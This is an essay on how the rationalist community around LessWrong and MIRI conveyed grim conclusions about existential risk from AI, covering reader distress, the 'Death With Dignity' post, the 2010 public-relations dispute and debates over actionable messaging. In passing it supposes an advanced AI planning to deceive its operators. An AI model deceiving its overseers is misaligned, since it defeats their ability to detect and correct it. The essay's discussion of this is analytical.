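# Whether a rationalist community can persuade people of grim conclusions about existential risk without making them unhappy or passive

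## The question and where it arose

The rationalist community is a movement that formed around LessWrong, a community blog about how to reason well. Its members study probability and the systematic errors of human judgement, and many of them also think humanity has a substantial chance of destroying itself. *Rationality community*, a reference entry on the neighbouring EA Forum website, lists both cognitive bias and existential risk among the community's interests. Around 2010, writers on LessWrong wanted readers to accept that a catastrophe might end human history within their own lifetimes, and to work against it. Some readers were convinced and became miserable, some agreed but did nothing, and others stopped reading. People still disagree about what, if anything, the writers should have done about this.

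In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He used "existential risk" for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. A conventional world war would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it. His list included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person. In his example, such a machine is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. Bostrom suspected that scholars had neglected the subject partly because it was depressing, and he assured readers that the point was not "to wallow in gloom and doom". In this report, the "grim conclusion" is the belief that an existential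 catastrophe is a substantial possibility, often within the believer's own lifetime.

### An institute in need of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence theorist who started LessWrong, came to the grim conclusion after first trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) for that purpose in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the institute's own history, he realised within about three years that making such a machine share human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. The institute sold its annual conference to Singularity University in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) so that nobody would confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013).

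Research went slowly, and Yudkowsky came to think that the problem was a shortage of people. *History of Less Wrong*, by the wiki contributor Deku-shrub, describes him on a mailing list around 2001, frustrated that his correspondents could not think in ways he found obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He withdrew to work on AI safety alone, made less progress than he wanted, and then began teaching the reasoning skills the research required, so that he could find and train others to do it. From 2006 he wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Its theme, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. His posts there became the initial content for LessWrong in February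 2009.

So from its first day, LessWrong was a place to look for recruits as well as a site for accurate belief. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute set out to cultivate the site as a resource for itself and to recruit supporters there. By the end of 2012 it judged that this had worked. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that the institute's supporters had become numerous enough to include qualified researchers, and asked for donations to hire them. Two months later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the institute's shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

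In *Rationality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that LessWrong had a "not-so-hidden agenda". Many causes benefit when people reason better, because seeing the case for them takes a little more rationality than usual. His own institute was the extreme case. He did not expect every rationalist he trained to care about it, and he asked supporters of each cause to be willing to stop talking about it for a while, even if they thought it was the best cause ever.

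The same essay makes an observation about motivation that comes up repeatedly in the later dispute. The incoming president of an organisation that Yudkowsky leaves unnamed had noticed that it had little luck telling people its work was the best thing they could do, whereas the X-Prize Foundation had done very well by offering rich people a *cool* thing to do. Yudkowsky thought this made sense in hindsight. Calling something "best" adds little motivation beyond calling it "cool", raises the burden of proof, and invites a comparison with every other good deed that leaves people less willing to do any of them. He thought donors run short of willpower more than money, and concluded that people are nothing like maximizers of expected utility.

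### How the arithmetic uses up every evening

Expected utility is a way of ranking actions when their results are uncertain. For each action one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU(action) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose one rescue plan is certain to save five people, while another has a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred and otherwise saves nobody. The first plan has an expected value of 5 lives. The second has an expected value of (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 0) = 10 lives, so it is the better choice under the rule, although it will probably fail.

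Existential risk puts an enormous number into the u column. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, had drawn attention to it decades earlier. He argued that the Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and that on a utilitarian view the worst thing about the destruction of mankind would be the loss of all the happiness still to come. A billion years is ten million centuries, which at ten billion lives a century makes 10¹⁷ lives. If someone works an hour of overtime instead of playing board games, donates the wages, and thereby lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the expected gain is 10¹⁷ × 10⁻¹² = 100,000 lives. These figures are invented, but even if the donor has overestimated the effect ten-thousandfold, the hour of overtime is still worth ten lives, and the donor faces the same choice in the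 next hour.

The calculation rests on three assumptions that a critic can attack. The first is that a large enough prize can make up for any probability of winning it, however small. The second is that people who may never exist count as much as people alive now. The third is that an hour of rest has no effect on the hours of work that follow. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first two. The LessWrong readers who tried to help a fellow reader in 2011 mainly disputed the third.

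### April 2011

That April a LessWrong user asked other users what rationality had done for them. Several answers were positive. One reader said they could now disagree with people without thinking them evil or inferior. Another said the site had pushed them to seek help for mental illness and helped them discover that they had long-term goals at all. A more rueful reader said they had given up comforting lies but had not found many comforting truths to replace them.

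A user called XiXiDu wrote that, most of all, it had made him sad, and that the worst part was expected utility. He argued that anyone who took expected utility seriously would put off enjoyment for ever. A mountaineer would postpone climbing until it was safer, or until after the Singularity (the hoped-for point at which smarter-than-human machines transform the world). Even after the Singularity, the mountaineer would not climb, because the resources would do more good in defending a galactic civilisation against hostile aliens, and then in fixing the heat death of the universe. People who doubted the risk from AI would still have some other existential risk to address, and after that, poverty in some distant country. Such work would never reach diminishing returns, and the tools meant to serve a person's values would end up replacing them.

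Yudkowsky wrote in reply that he was in New York for twenty days solely to find out how rationalists in the Bay Area and elsewhere could have as much fun as the ones there. He was doing this "because I want to save the world". The New York group had been meeting for almost two years, and one member had written that before it took off, he had not believed life could be so much fun.

Yudkowsky set out the theory behind the visit in *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians*, a letter he sent the group between his first and second visits and posted that same month. He imagined a future in which rationalists would become formidable, improve everything in sight, and attract newcomers by enjoying themselves: "the more fun we have the more people will want to join us". He had understood the importance of that last part only after seeing New York, and he told the members it was okay to come just for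 fun. But he also warned that effort spent on people the group could not help would make it less fun and put off newcomers. He suggested a fixed period, perhaps four months, for trying to bring a struggling member up to standard. If by then the member took out more than he put in and still made the group less fun, the group should dismiss him. Yudkowsky was writing about competence there and did not have anyone like XiXiDu in mind. But if fun is valuable because it brings in recruits, an unhappy member makes recruiting harder.

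XiXiDu had expected this kind of answer. When someone told him to remember to enjoy himself along the way, he replied that he knew the argument but could not grasp it. To play a game, he would first have to remind himself that he really wanted to solve friendly AI, the problem of building a superintelligence that is safe for people, and then justify the game as a means to that. He did not think he could. He argued that unhappiness does not kill anyone, and that he could work overtime building streets and give the money to SIAI. He saw "simply no excuse to have fun", because a few decades of misery could not outweigh the expected value of a good outcome for the world.

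Several people tried to answer XiXiDu on his own terms. One wrote that play is maintenance, like eating reasonably and exercising, and that no one can reach any goal without it. The leading figure in friendly AI, this commenter said, had noticed that his own work suffered when he allowed himself no time to play. Guilt at not doing more would make XiXiDu less effective, so by his own standard he ought to drop it. Another commenter asked whether he was devoting every moment to the problem, supposed that he was not, and admitted to doing no better. This commenter expected that reasoning as XiXiDu did would make the subject unbearable to think about and leave them neither happy nor productive, and advised starting from where one is and doing more as one becomes able.

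These replies correct the board-games example, which left out the value of an evening off if it improves the next day's work. But they keep XiXiDu's premise that leisure needs an excuse, and they justify only as much leisure as a person needs to work well. Someone who already feels guilty about resting can still feel guilty about resting more than the work requires.

One commenter went further and objected that XiXiDu was reasoning from a "God's Eye Point of View", as though he did not exist and had no needs of his own. The commenter compared those needs to a car's need for oil as well as petrol, which makes it pointless to complain that the oil wastes hydrocarbons. The commenter also described an "emotional immune system", an affection for oneself that helps a person resist damaging ideas and that someone who has lost it may need to rebuild gradually. Finally, the commenter asked whether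 XiXiDu would want all the people he hoped to help to put off their own pleasure indefinitely. This is a better argument than the one from maintenance because it makes the helper's enjoyment count for the same reason as everyone else's, but it does not settle how much that enjoyment counts against 10¹⁷ lives.

One reader also questioned whether the reasoning was sound, asking what remained of XiXiDu's fears if one rejected Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward that has only a minute chance of being real. The reply was that nobody had shown why an expected-utility maximizer should refuse the stranger, and that the fears were legitimate until someone did. Another reader attributed the difficulty to the medium. This reader told XiXiDu that other people were not taking the same thing away from the blog, and that he might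 need friends to talk to in person, which a blog could not supply.

### What the question runs together

One thread cannot show how common XiXiDu's experience was, but this one separates four outcomes that people usually discuss as one. Readers may *accept* the grim conclusion. They may feel *distress*, meaning lasting anxiety, guilt, hopelessness or low mood, whether or not a doctor would call it a disorder. They may *act*, by giving money, changing career or doing research. They may *continue to listen*, or stop reading and not come back. Passivity here means accepting the conclusion without acting on it.

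XiXiDu accepted the reasoning, or at least could not dismiss it, and was unhappy. He was clearly still listening. He mentioned overtime and donations as things he could do, but did not claim to have done them. The commenter who foresaw being unable to think about the subject described a different outcome, in which distress makes people stop listening and therefore stop acting. Yudkowsky accepted the conclusion and acted on it, and he also went to New York to study fun.

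The evidence has to be judged separately for each outcome, because donations can rise while donors are miserable, and members can be cheerful while doing nothing. A survey of current LessWrong readers also misses everyone who left because of distress. The source of the distress matters too. XiXiDu said little about fear of dying in a catastrophe. He was troubled by a duty with no upper limit, which he thought would remain even if he changed his mind about AI, so a remedy for fear might do nothing for that kind of guilt.

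Readers in 2026 can no longer regard advanced AI as hypothetical, as most people who read the thread in 2011 could. The question now reaches many people who have never heard of LessWrong.

People in and around the community have given four answers to this question. Some think writers should say plainly what they believe and trust readers to cope. Others would adapt the message to its audience and tie it to something that audience can do, a position that became public in a 2010 dispute over the institute's public relations. A third group would leave the message as it is and teach people how to live with the belief. A fourth group, made up of critics, sees the distress as evidence against the message or the community, and some of them say the ideas themselves do harm.

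## The view that grim conclusions should be stated plainly

The simplest reason to state a grim conclusion plainly is that people can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of. Reassurance can also do harm by reaching the people who are causing the danger. A LessWrong commenter argued in 2022 that telling people AI safety is easy may attract researchers to the problem, but it also persuades AI developers to carry on, since someone else seems to be handling it. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI argued that high and low estimates of the risk are both claims about the world, so a community should not hold the high ones to a stricter standard. If it does, members with high estimates will keep quiet, and everyone else will underestimate how many of them there are.

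These reasons matter little if readers cannot bear the message. To argue that readers can, people in the community have quoted a few lines by Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist.

### The Litany of Gendlin

LessWrong readers turn to a passage by Gendlin, which they call the Litany of Gendlin, when they would rather not find something out. It begins, "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." Gendlin adds that keeping quiet about a truth does not make it go away, and that nobody can live in a situation that is not real. He ends, "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it."

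Laid out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. If something is true, it is true whether or not anyone admits it.
2. So people are already living with it, including those who do not know about it.
3. People can bear what they are already living with.
4. So they can bear to know it.

One reader gave the example of someone who avoids the doctor because being ill is too terrible to imagine. That person is already ill, and staying home will not help.

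A critic on LessWrong objected that the argument equivocates between enduring a fact, in step 2, and enduring *knowing* the fact, in step 4, which may be much harder. Soldiers heading for the beaches on D-Day already faced the odds of being killed, but the critic did not think telling them the odds would have done them a favour. The critic also mentioned a dying person who believes in heaven, and an addict whose recovery relies on a belief in healing crystals. The critic agreed that facing the truth is sometimes better, but said this shows only that some knowledge is better than some ignorance.

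Another reader replied that these examples confuse whether to argue with a false belief and whether the belief is good for the person who holds it. Someone can decline to spend a dying person's last hour arguing about heaven without thinking that the false belief is good for them. This reply answers the deathbed example but not the one about the soldiers, and the critic is right about the logic. The fact that something was already true doesn't show that people can bear to know it, because that depends on the people and on what they learn.

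The litany's argument also depends on the belief being true. The grim conclusion is a probability estimate that well-informed people disagree about. If no catastrophe is coming, nobody is already enduring one, and a reader who grieves over it suffers without benefit. Gendlin's lines may give someone the courage to look at the evidence, but they cannot make up for a writer's overconfidence.

Other readers objected to the claim that owning up to a truth never makes anything worse. Suppose a shared belief is part of what makes some friends a group. A member who finds out that the belief is false, and admits it, may lose all of them. Defenders of the litany answered that Gendlin means only the fact itself. A gay man who admits to himself that he is gay does not change that fact. If he tells a homophobic friend, he may lose the friend, but telling is a separate act. The objectors were not satisfied,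 because people care about their whole situation, not only the one fact, and few can keep up a lie to their friends for long.

If the litany covers only what people admit to themselves, as the defenders say, then it is advice for readers. A writer deciding whether to tell thousands of strangers a grim conclusion needs another argument for publishing it.

The best available argument for stating grim conclusions plainly is that people who know about a danger can respond to it. A commenter imagined living in a bad neighbourhood and explaining away the gunshots as cars backfiring and the fight next door as somebody's television. The police are just as likely to break down the wrong door whether or not the tenant admits the danger, but only a tenant who admits it will think of moving. The commenter granted that admitting it is less comfortable. Another reader, who suffered from depression, preferred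 being accurate and sad to deluded and happy, because a happy delusion tends to end in a real disaster, while an accurate person can do something about the causes of the sadness.

Under this defence, knowing the truth is often worth the pain, especially when the person can act on it, though people may not be able to bear every truth. For example, generals planning a landing need to know the odds, while a soldier already in the landing craft can do little with them.

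### Two essays on living with a changed belief

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, an essay from October 2008, Yudkowsky asked what a twelfth-century peasant could do to escape annihilation, and answered "Nothing." He had invented the essay's thought experiment to destroy his own optimism. As a child in an Orthodox Jewish family, he had taken for granted that God would step in before things became too horrible. Long after he stopped believing in God, he still felt that human extinction was somehow not allowed.

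The thought experiment uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The starting pattern and the rules determine everything that follows. Yudkowsky imagined that people evolve in such a world and that one of them, a Genghis Khan, murders a million others and dies rich and happy. Nothing prevents this, because the rules concern only cells and their neighbours. He argued that our universe is like this. He thought that many atheists still trust something such as democracy or technology never to lead to anything really bad, and that they are not ready to argue about how probable a disaster is until they can picture a universe in which it simply happens.

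He did not promise that readers would feel all right afterwards. He suggested that those who wanted to keep their biases for the sake of happiness consider not reading on. He told anyone who values happiness above everything to think about the fragility of life just long enough to take a few precautions: wear a seatbelt, get health insurance, sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival) and occasionally donate to an organisation working on existential risk. Beyond that, he said, meditating on the subject would not help them. He was writing for people who had "something to protect", and he thought that anyone planning to face a challenge where a single failure means death must not avoid such thoughts. To avoid creating needless despair, he added that people might one day build the protections that physics does not provide.

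This is a much more cautious position than the litany. Yudkowsky excused readers who did not mean to act on the knowledge. But that does not help someone like XiXiDu, who had something to protect and was miserable because of it. One reader of the essay offered a partial answer, writing that babies cry because crying brings an adult, but humanity has no adults to call except itself, so despair is useless and people should ask what they can do to make things better. That is sensible, but unhappy people can rarely stop being unhappy just because they learn that it is useless.

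Luke Muehlhauser's *On Being Okay with the Truth*, posted in May 2011 within weeks of XiXiDu's complaint, was more reassuring. Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director later that year, had admitted to himself in January 2007 that there was no God, and his hopes and moral beliefs had collapsed. He wrote to the host of an atheist radio show that he had been "absolutely miserable" since he began studying the historical Jesus. He compared his faith to a crutch for a broken leg and said he would avoid good atheist arguments because they were too compelling. Then he noticed that millions of people lived meaningful and moral lives without any god. When he later gave up other large beliefs, including moral absolutism, he was hardly upset. He concluded that people tend to "freak out" when their picture of the world changes, "But we get over it," and ended with Gendlin's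 lines.

A commenter pointed out that this conclusion was about "We humans", although every sentence leading up to it was about "I". Some people might be unable to handle the truth, or might handle it only under conditions that had so far applied to Muehlhauser.

The example is also a poor match for existential risk. Muehlhauser was afraid that life without God would have no meaning, and he recovered when he saw that this was false. Someone who expects a catastrophe is afraid of the catastrophe itself, and if the belief is correct, that fear is well founded. They also cannot look at millions of people who have already been through it and are fine. They may still recover, since people adapt to terrible news, but Muehlhauser's recovery is weak evidence that they will. In his email, he also describes a period when distress made him decide to stop listening to arguments.

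### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted his plainest statement of the grim conclusion, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and was not even going to try very hard. He expected that if researchers detected signs that an AI was planning to deceive its operators, managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would continue because competitors were close behind.

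He saw that this might leave people with no reason to work. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it still leaves it close to zero. So he proposed that people stop hoping to win and try to help humanity "die with dignity", and he defined dignity in terms of the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, then

log-odds = log₂ ( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

and an increase of 1 on this scale is one bit. Raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% takes the log-odds from about −9.96 to −8.96, a gain of one bit. Raising it from 50% to 50.1% adds the same one chance in a thousand, but gains only about 0.006 bits.

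Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so from any starting point, a plan that leads to a higher probability of survival also scores higher on this scale. The scale changes how progress looks to the person making it. Someone who doubles a tiny chance of survival has made a measurable gain they can be proud of, even if they still expect to die. Yudkowsky added, half joking, that anyone who earned humanity one dignity point would personally die with a hundred.

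He did not mean that people should give up, and said that accepting death quietly would not improve the odds of survival. But he said he was trying a little less hard himself. He had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and felt he could now be kinder to himself. By his own account, then, his effort fell as his outlook grew grimmer, though years of exhaustion were part of the reason.

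Much of the post argues against false hope. Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme who reasons that if it cannot work, everyone is dead anyway, so one may as well assume that it will. He replied that people who reason like this seldom stop at one convenient assumption. They make another with each new piece of bad news and do not keep count. After three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He also thought that plans in a new and dangerous field nearly always do worse than expected, so a plan that looks 40% likely to succeed has practically no chance. He added that desperate schemes take money and people away from realistic work and often do damage.

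Yudkowsky expected that if humanity did survive, it would be because something turned out easier than he thought, in a way he could not predict. In his view, the people able to use that luck would be those who had kept looking at their real situation and preparing for it. This is the best part of his case, because it explains how an accurate belief can be useful even when it is the belief that success is very unlikely. But the argument applies equally against false despair, since a person who wrongly believes that nothing can succeed will also miss the opportunity.

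He said that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that this had not worked either. Yet, as in 2008, he excused some readers from facing the conclusion. When a worried reader asks in the closing questions and answers whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" He adds that readers who prefer to trust the many serious people who expect decades of warning will probably be happier and more productive if they do.

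### How readers took it

The joke made the message less plain. One commenter took so long to work out whether the post gave Yudkowsky's real views that they hesitated to call it candid. A MIRI colleague eventually explained, with his approval, that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. MIRI had not given up, and its staff did not all share his estimate. The five MIRI researchers who replied to a survey the year before had given estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%.

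The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader wrote that seeing so many people approve of it "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". This reader had not enjoyed the post, did not expect it to make them happier or more productive in reducing the risk, and could not see how it would help anyone else. Someone who had just read a research report on alignment and found its strategy unworkable replied that the report and Yudkowsky's post together had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". Others described similar reactions, and one of them was reorganising their life. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader said that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping with it.

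When asked about their plans, the newly convinced reader said they would spend four days thinking about alignment to see whether they could make progress. They lived in Europe, knew of no organisation there that did such work, and expected it to remain a hobby. This is more action than most people take after reading a blog post, but much less than one would expect from the announcement.

Many critics accepted the estimate or did not address it, and objected to the attitude instead. A popular comment called the goal of dying with dignity "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. The commenter wanted to work towards a wonderful future and doubted that they would fight as hard for a dignified death. The post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but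 rejects Yudkowsky's framing as "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. *Success without dignity* disputes the forecast itself. Its author had heard no knockdown argument for doom and could picture humanity getting through without handling the problem especially well, but admitted that many people would find this picture vague and wishful.

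The comments show that the same words can move one person to work and leave another miserable, but not which happened more often or whether the post did more good than harm. Commenters are a small and unusual part of the readership, and people who closed the page and stayed away from the subject didn't comment. If the post brought ten people into alignment research and drove a hundred away, the thread might look just as it does. The vote count is no better a measure, since some people said they voted for the post because they valued its candour, and it may still have made them unhappy. Commenters were also reporting what they felt or intended that week, and nobody compared them with similar people who had read a gentler version.

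MIRI became more committed to speaking plainly after this. In a strategy update, it described candid communication as a good default and as a way to make its ideas ones that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. It announced in its newsletter that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority (MIRI, 2024). In 2025, MIRI published *The Problem*, a general introduction to AI as an extinction threat, shortly before Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

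The forecast was as grim as before, but MIRI had changed its mind about what might help. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that even if two leading AI companies listened and held back, a third would destroy the world about a year later. By 2024 MIRI was relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development, which could also stop the third company.

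## The view that the message should be fitted to its audience and to action

A writer who states a grim conclusion plainly can still lose readers who decide the writer is a crank. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (August 2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics writing as multifoliaterose, argued that Yudkowsky was losing readers this way. The post began a long dispute about how the Singularity Institute presented itself. Later writers who cared about how readers receive a grim message also wanted it to come with something for the reader to do.

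### The public-relations dispute of 2010

The student wanted more people to think seriously about existential risk, but thought that talking about it would help only if listeners found the speaker credible. People think less of a claim that sounds absurd, and if they know that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, they may think less of that cause too. The student took this idea from another LessWrong writer, Yvain, who compared the mind to the site's voting system, with someone who is allergic to cats voting "cats" down a couple of points. The reaction is stronger if the speaker seems to be grasping for status, and other people then avoid the subject so as not to be associated with it. A speaker with low credibility can therefore increase the risk by warning about it, even if the warnings are true.

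The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up. Listeners could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, and they could not check whether it was true. Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about existential risk.

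The student concluded that donating to SIAI was probably doing harm, and that donors should withhold their money and tell the institute they would give only if staff took great care not to make claims people could not believe. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, agreed that there had been some damage but thought the institute had done more good than harm. The student understood Vassar's position to be that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting.

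Several commenters discussed which people the institute needed. One newcomer thought the post was, if anything, an understatement. This reader should have been easy to win over, because they liked contrarian ideas and Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already convinced them that the risk deserved more attention. Yet they kept coming across things that looked like crackpottery. The worst was a recent row in which abuse had driven a user called Roko off the site. Another commenter preferred a few really good rationalists as allies to many mediocre ones who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing, and so cared mainly about the top 5% of the audience. The same commenter conceded that how fast ideas spread still matters, because it determines the size of that audience. In reply to a similar point, the student said that people who dismiss Yudkowsky too quickly can be perfectly rational about other things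 and might make useful researchers.

Other readers had come to the subject because of Yudkowsky's manner. One used to watch his online video debates dreading the moment he would have to back-pedal, and came to admire him for answering honestly without sounding mad. This reader would have stopped listening if he had waffled. The student accepted that such people existed but still thought the outlandish claims repelled people on average. Nobody in the discussion could establish the average effect, because the student was generalising from acquaintances at graduate school and Yudkowsky's defenders were people he had not driven away.

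One commenter thought the institute had a deeper problem than public relations. People who study epidemics have to get past peer reviewers and win grants, so other experts test their claims before the public hears them. An institute worried about AI should be in close touch with AI researchers in computer science departments, but this one seemed cut off from them. I think this diagnosis is better than the student's, because an organisation that can answer expert objections becomes more credible without toning down its claims.

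The student's critical posts were poorly received, and on 1 October the student published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes. The student had started the series during the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer. The student had also criticised without praising, kept writing while upset, and announced very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons. A comparison with charities in the developing world had led readers to suspect hostility to the whole cause. As a result, some of the people the student most wanted to influence stopped taking the criticism seriously, as the original post would have predicted. But one mistake, not showing the drafts to anyone at the institute, had little to do with manner. The student learned from Shulman afterwards that some of the criticism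 rested on misconceptions, which more tact would not have corrected.

In the reflection, the student also answered Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who had written that changing one's apparent level of confidence is "equivalent to lying". The student pointed out that a writer who gives the reasons before the conclusion sounds less certain, at least at first, without lying. This supports changing the order of an argument, but not every kind of tact, and where emphasis becomes deception is a separate dispute.

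In February 2014 the student added a note to the original post, saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, that the concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than the student thought at the time, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI in 2014. The post's general argument about credibility is still plausible, but there is little evidence about how many people the institute lost.

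### The order of "Facing the Singularity"

In 2010, a sceptic complained that the institute's case was hidden in an enormous number of posts, and asked for one introduction that explained why to take the risk seriously and why to give money. Muehlhauser wrote something close to this in *Facing the Singularity*, which he published online a chapter at a time in 2011 and 2012 and later renamed *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. When he announced the *'Facing the Singularity' podcast*, he said that he was writing concise explanations for people to pass on to others, and that the donor Jaan Tallinn was already passing them on.

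The first chapter, *My Own Story*, opens with the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence this century and that nothing in history will matter more. Muehlhauser then introduces himself as a former evangelical Christian who had run a popular atheist blog. He imagines a critic saying that he replaced the return of Christ with a superintelligence, admits that this is partly true, and asks readers to take him with "a solid serving of salt". He was trying to address the credibility problem before making any arguments. One reader still worried that people would see only a man who had exchanged one religion for another.

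The next eight chapters cover reasoning and intelligence. Muehlhauser then prepares readers for bad news in *Don't Flinch Away* with the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who hid in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he could not accept that Japan had lost the war. To avoid Onoda's mistake, Muehlhauser recommends a "line of retreat". Before weighing the evidence for an unwelcome belief, people should picture the world in which it is true and decide what they would do there, so that fear interferes less with their judgement.

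Muehlhauser introduces the danger in the eleventh chapter, *No God to Save Us* (2012). Drawing on Yudkowsky's essay about a universe without protection, he writes that physics allows human extinction, whether or not people can bear to think about it. Two more chapters explain why human values are fragile and how machine intelligence might increase explosively. In the fourteenth, *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, he compares humanity to a boulder on a mountaintop that must soon roll down one side or the other. He says safety research is losing a race with research that makes AI more capable. Under the heading "Action, Today" he suggests donating to organisations such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and persuading others to take AI safety seriously, especially AI researchers, philanthropists, clever young people and people with influence.

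Muehlhauser leaves the hopeful part for last, in *Engineering Utopia*. He describes a future without pain, ageing or poverty, in which people can spend whole lifetimes in simulated worlds, and ends by asking readers which way they will push the boulder.

Someone who reads the book straight through gets the author's credentials, some preparation, the danger, a course of action and then the hope. People who followed it as a serial read the chapter on extinction on 5 January 2012 and had very little to do about the danger until the chapter on solutions appeared on 3 March. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, a reader who had reached the ninth chapter wrote that this was clearly a big deal, "but now what?" Muehlhauser replied that the book wasn't finished, and that he should probably end each chapter by hinting at the next.

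Other readers asked whom the site was for. He said he would try to answer that later and that he wished he had more time to test his writing on audiences. One reader understood the new title as part of MIRI's effort to distance itself from hype, but thought that "intelligence explosion" sounded geeky and that the old title would sell more copies.

Two of the reactions count against the whole approach. A reader of the fourteenth chapter told Muehlhauser how "hopeless" it sounded, because humanity had known for decades about the slow harm done by its energy production and had failed to act, and AI would arrive much faster. This reader had been offered a course of action but despaired because they did not believe it would work. Another reader said that the line of retreat could not help them, because believing in an imminent Singularity would oblige them to give up everything else they valued,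 including their work on social problems, and put all possible resources into it. XiXiDu made the same complaint about unlimited duty, and the hopeful last chapter could easily make the problem worse, since Muehlhauser says there that utopia will come only if people decide it matters more than "slight improvements to our already rich lives today".

### A test for pessimistic posts

More than a decade later, the EA Forum user tcelferact asked others there to keep pessimistic posts about AI actionable. Tcelferact found titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" extremely hard emotionally and used the forum less because of them. The user suspected that some authors were unknowingly relieving their own anxiety by making other people anxious. The user proposed that authors ask themselves "what action am I asking readers to take" and make sure they have a good answer, but did not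 want anyone to censor a realistic assessment.

A post can pass the test however grim it is. In a 2023 letter to *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. tcelferact found the letter harrowing but thought it passed easily, because Yudkowsky asked readers to support particular political measures.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, explained why despair might be useless. He argued that humans have only a few emotional responses to a collective threat. He compared despair and resignation to an animal playing dead, which may make a predator lose interest but will not stop an AI company from being reckless. Anger and moral outrage, he argued, move people to rally others. Miller acknowledged that these emotions also encourage tribalism, can lead to violence and get in the way of objective analysis. But he thought that effective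 altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money, were too afraid of them, and wrote that forbidding themselves outrage would leave them with little but despair. tcelferact had no objection to outrage as long as authors also said what they were doing and what they wanted readers to do.

Miller compared despair to playing dead but offered no evidence that despairing readers do less. Psychologists have tested whether frightening messages work better when people believe they can respond, and those experiments are a better guide. The analogy is also imperfect, because an animal stops playing dead as soon as the predator leaves, whereas a reader may despair for months.

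The main objection in the discussion was that accuracy matters more than the emotional climate. The commenter who raised it hoped the two would rarely conflict, but wanted authors to put truth first when they did. They usually don't conflict, because an author can add a suggestion at the end of a post without changing the probability at the top. The difficult case is an author who has bad news and knows of nothing readers can do about it. An author who applies the test strictly must then either keep quiet, so that readers underestimate the danger, or recommend something the author doesn't expect to help. I think such an author should publish and admit to having no answer. tcelferact called the test a "decent heuristic", which allows for exceptions like this.

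Someone else suggested tags that would let overwhelmed readers see fewer pessimistic posts. tcelferact was wary of letting people filter out only the bad news, and worried about missing something important.

### Why people find the risk hard to act on

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, has a practical interest in fitting the message to its audience. Its *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says that people find the risk hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on.

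They find the subject hard to bring up because they expect ridicule. People laughed when it first came up at the White House, and the AI researcher Jeff Clune said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Politicians also avoid technical subjects they might get wrong in public.

People find existential risk hard to believe in, partly because every previous prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and because most know the idea from films in which the hero wins. People who build AI would also have to admit that their life's work may be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said that he probably had not wanted to think about it too much. The arguments are also technical, and people tend to imagine that an intelligent machine will be wise and kind too.

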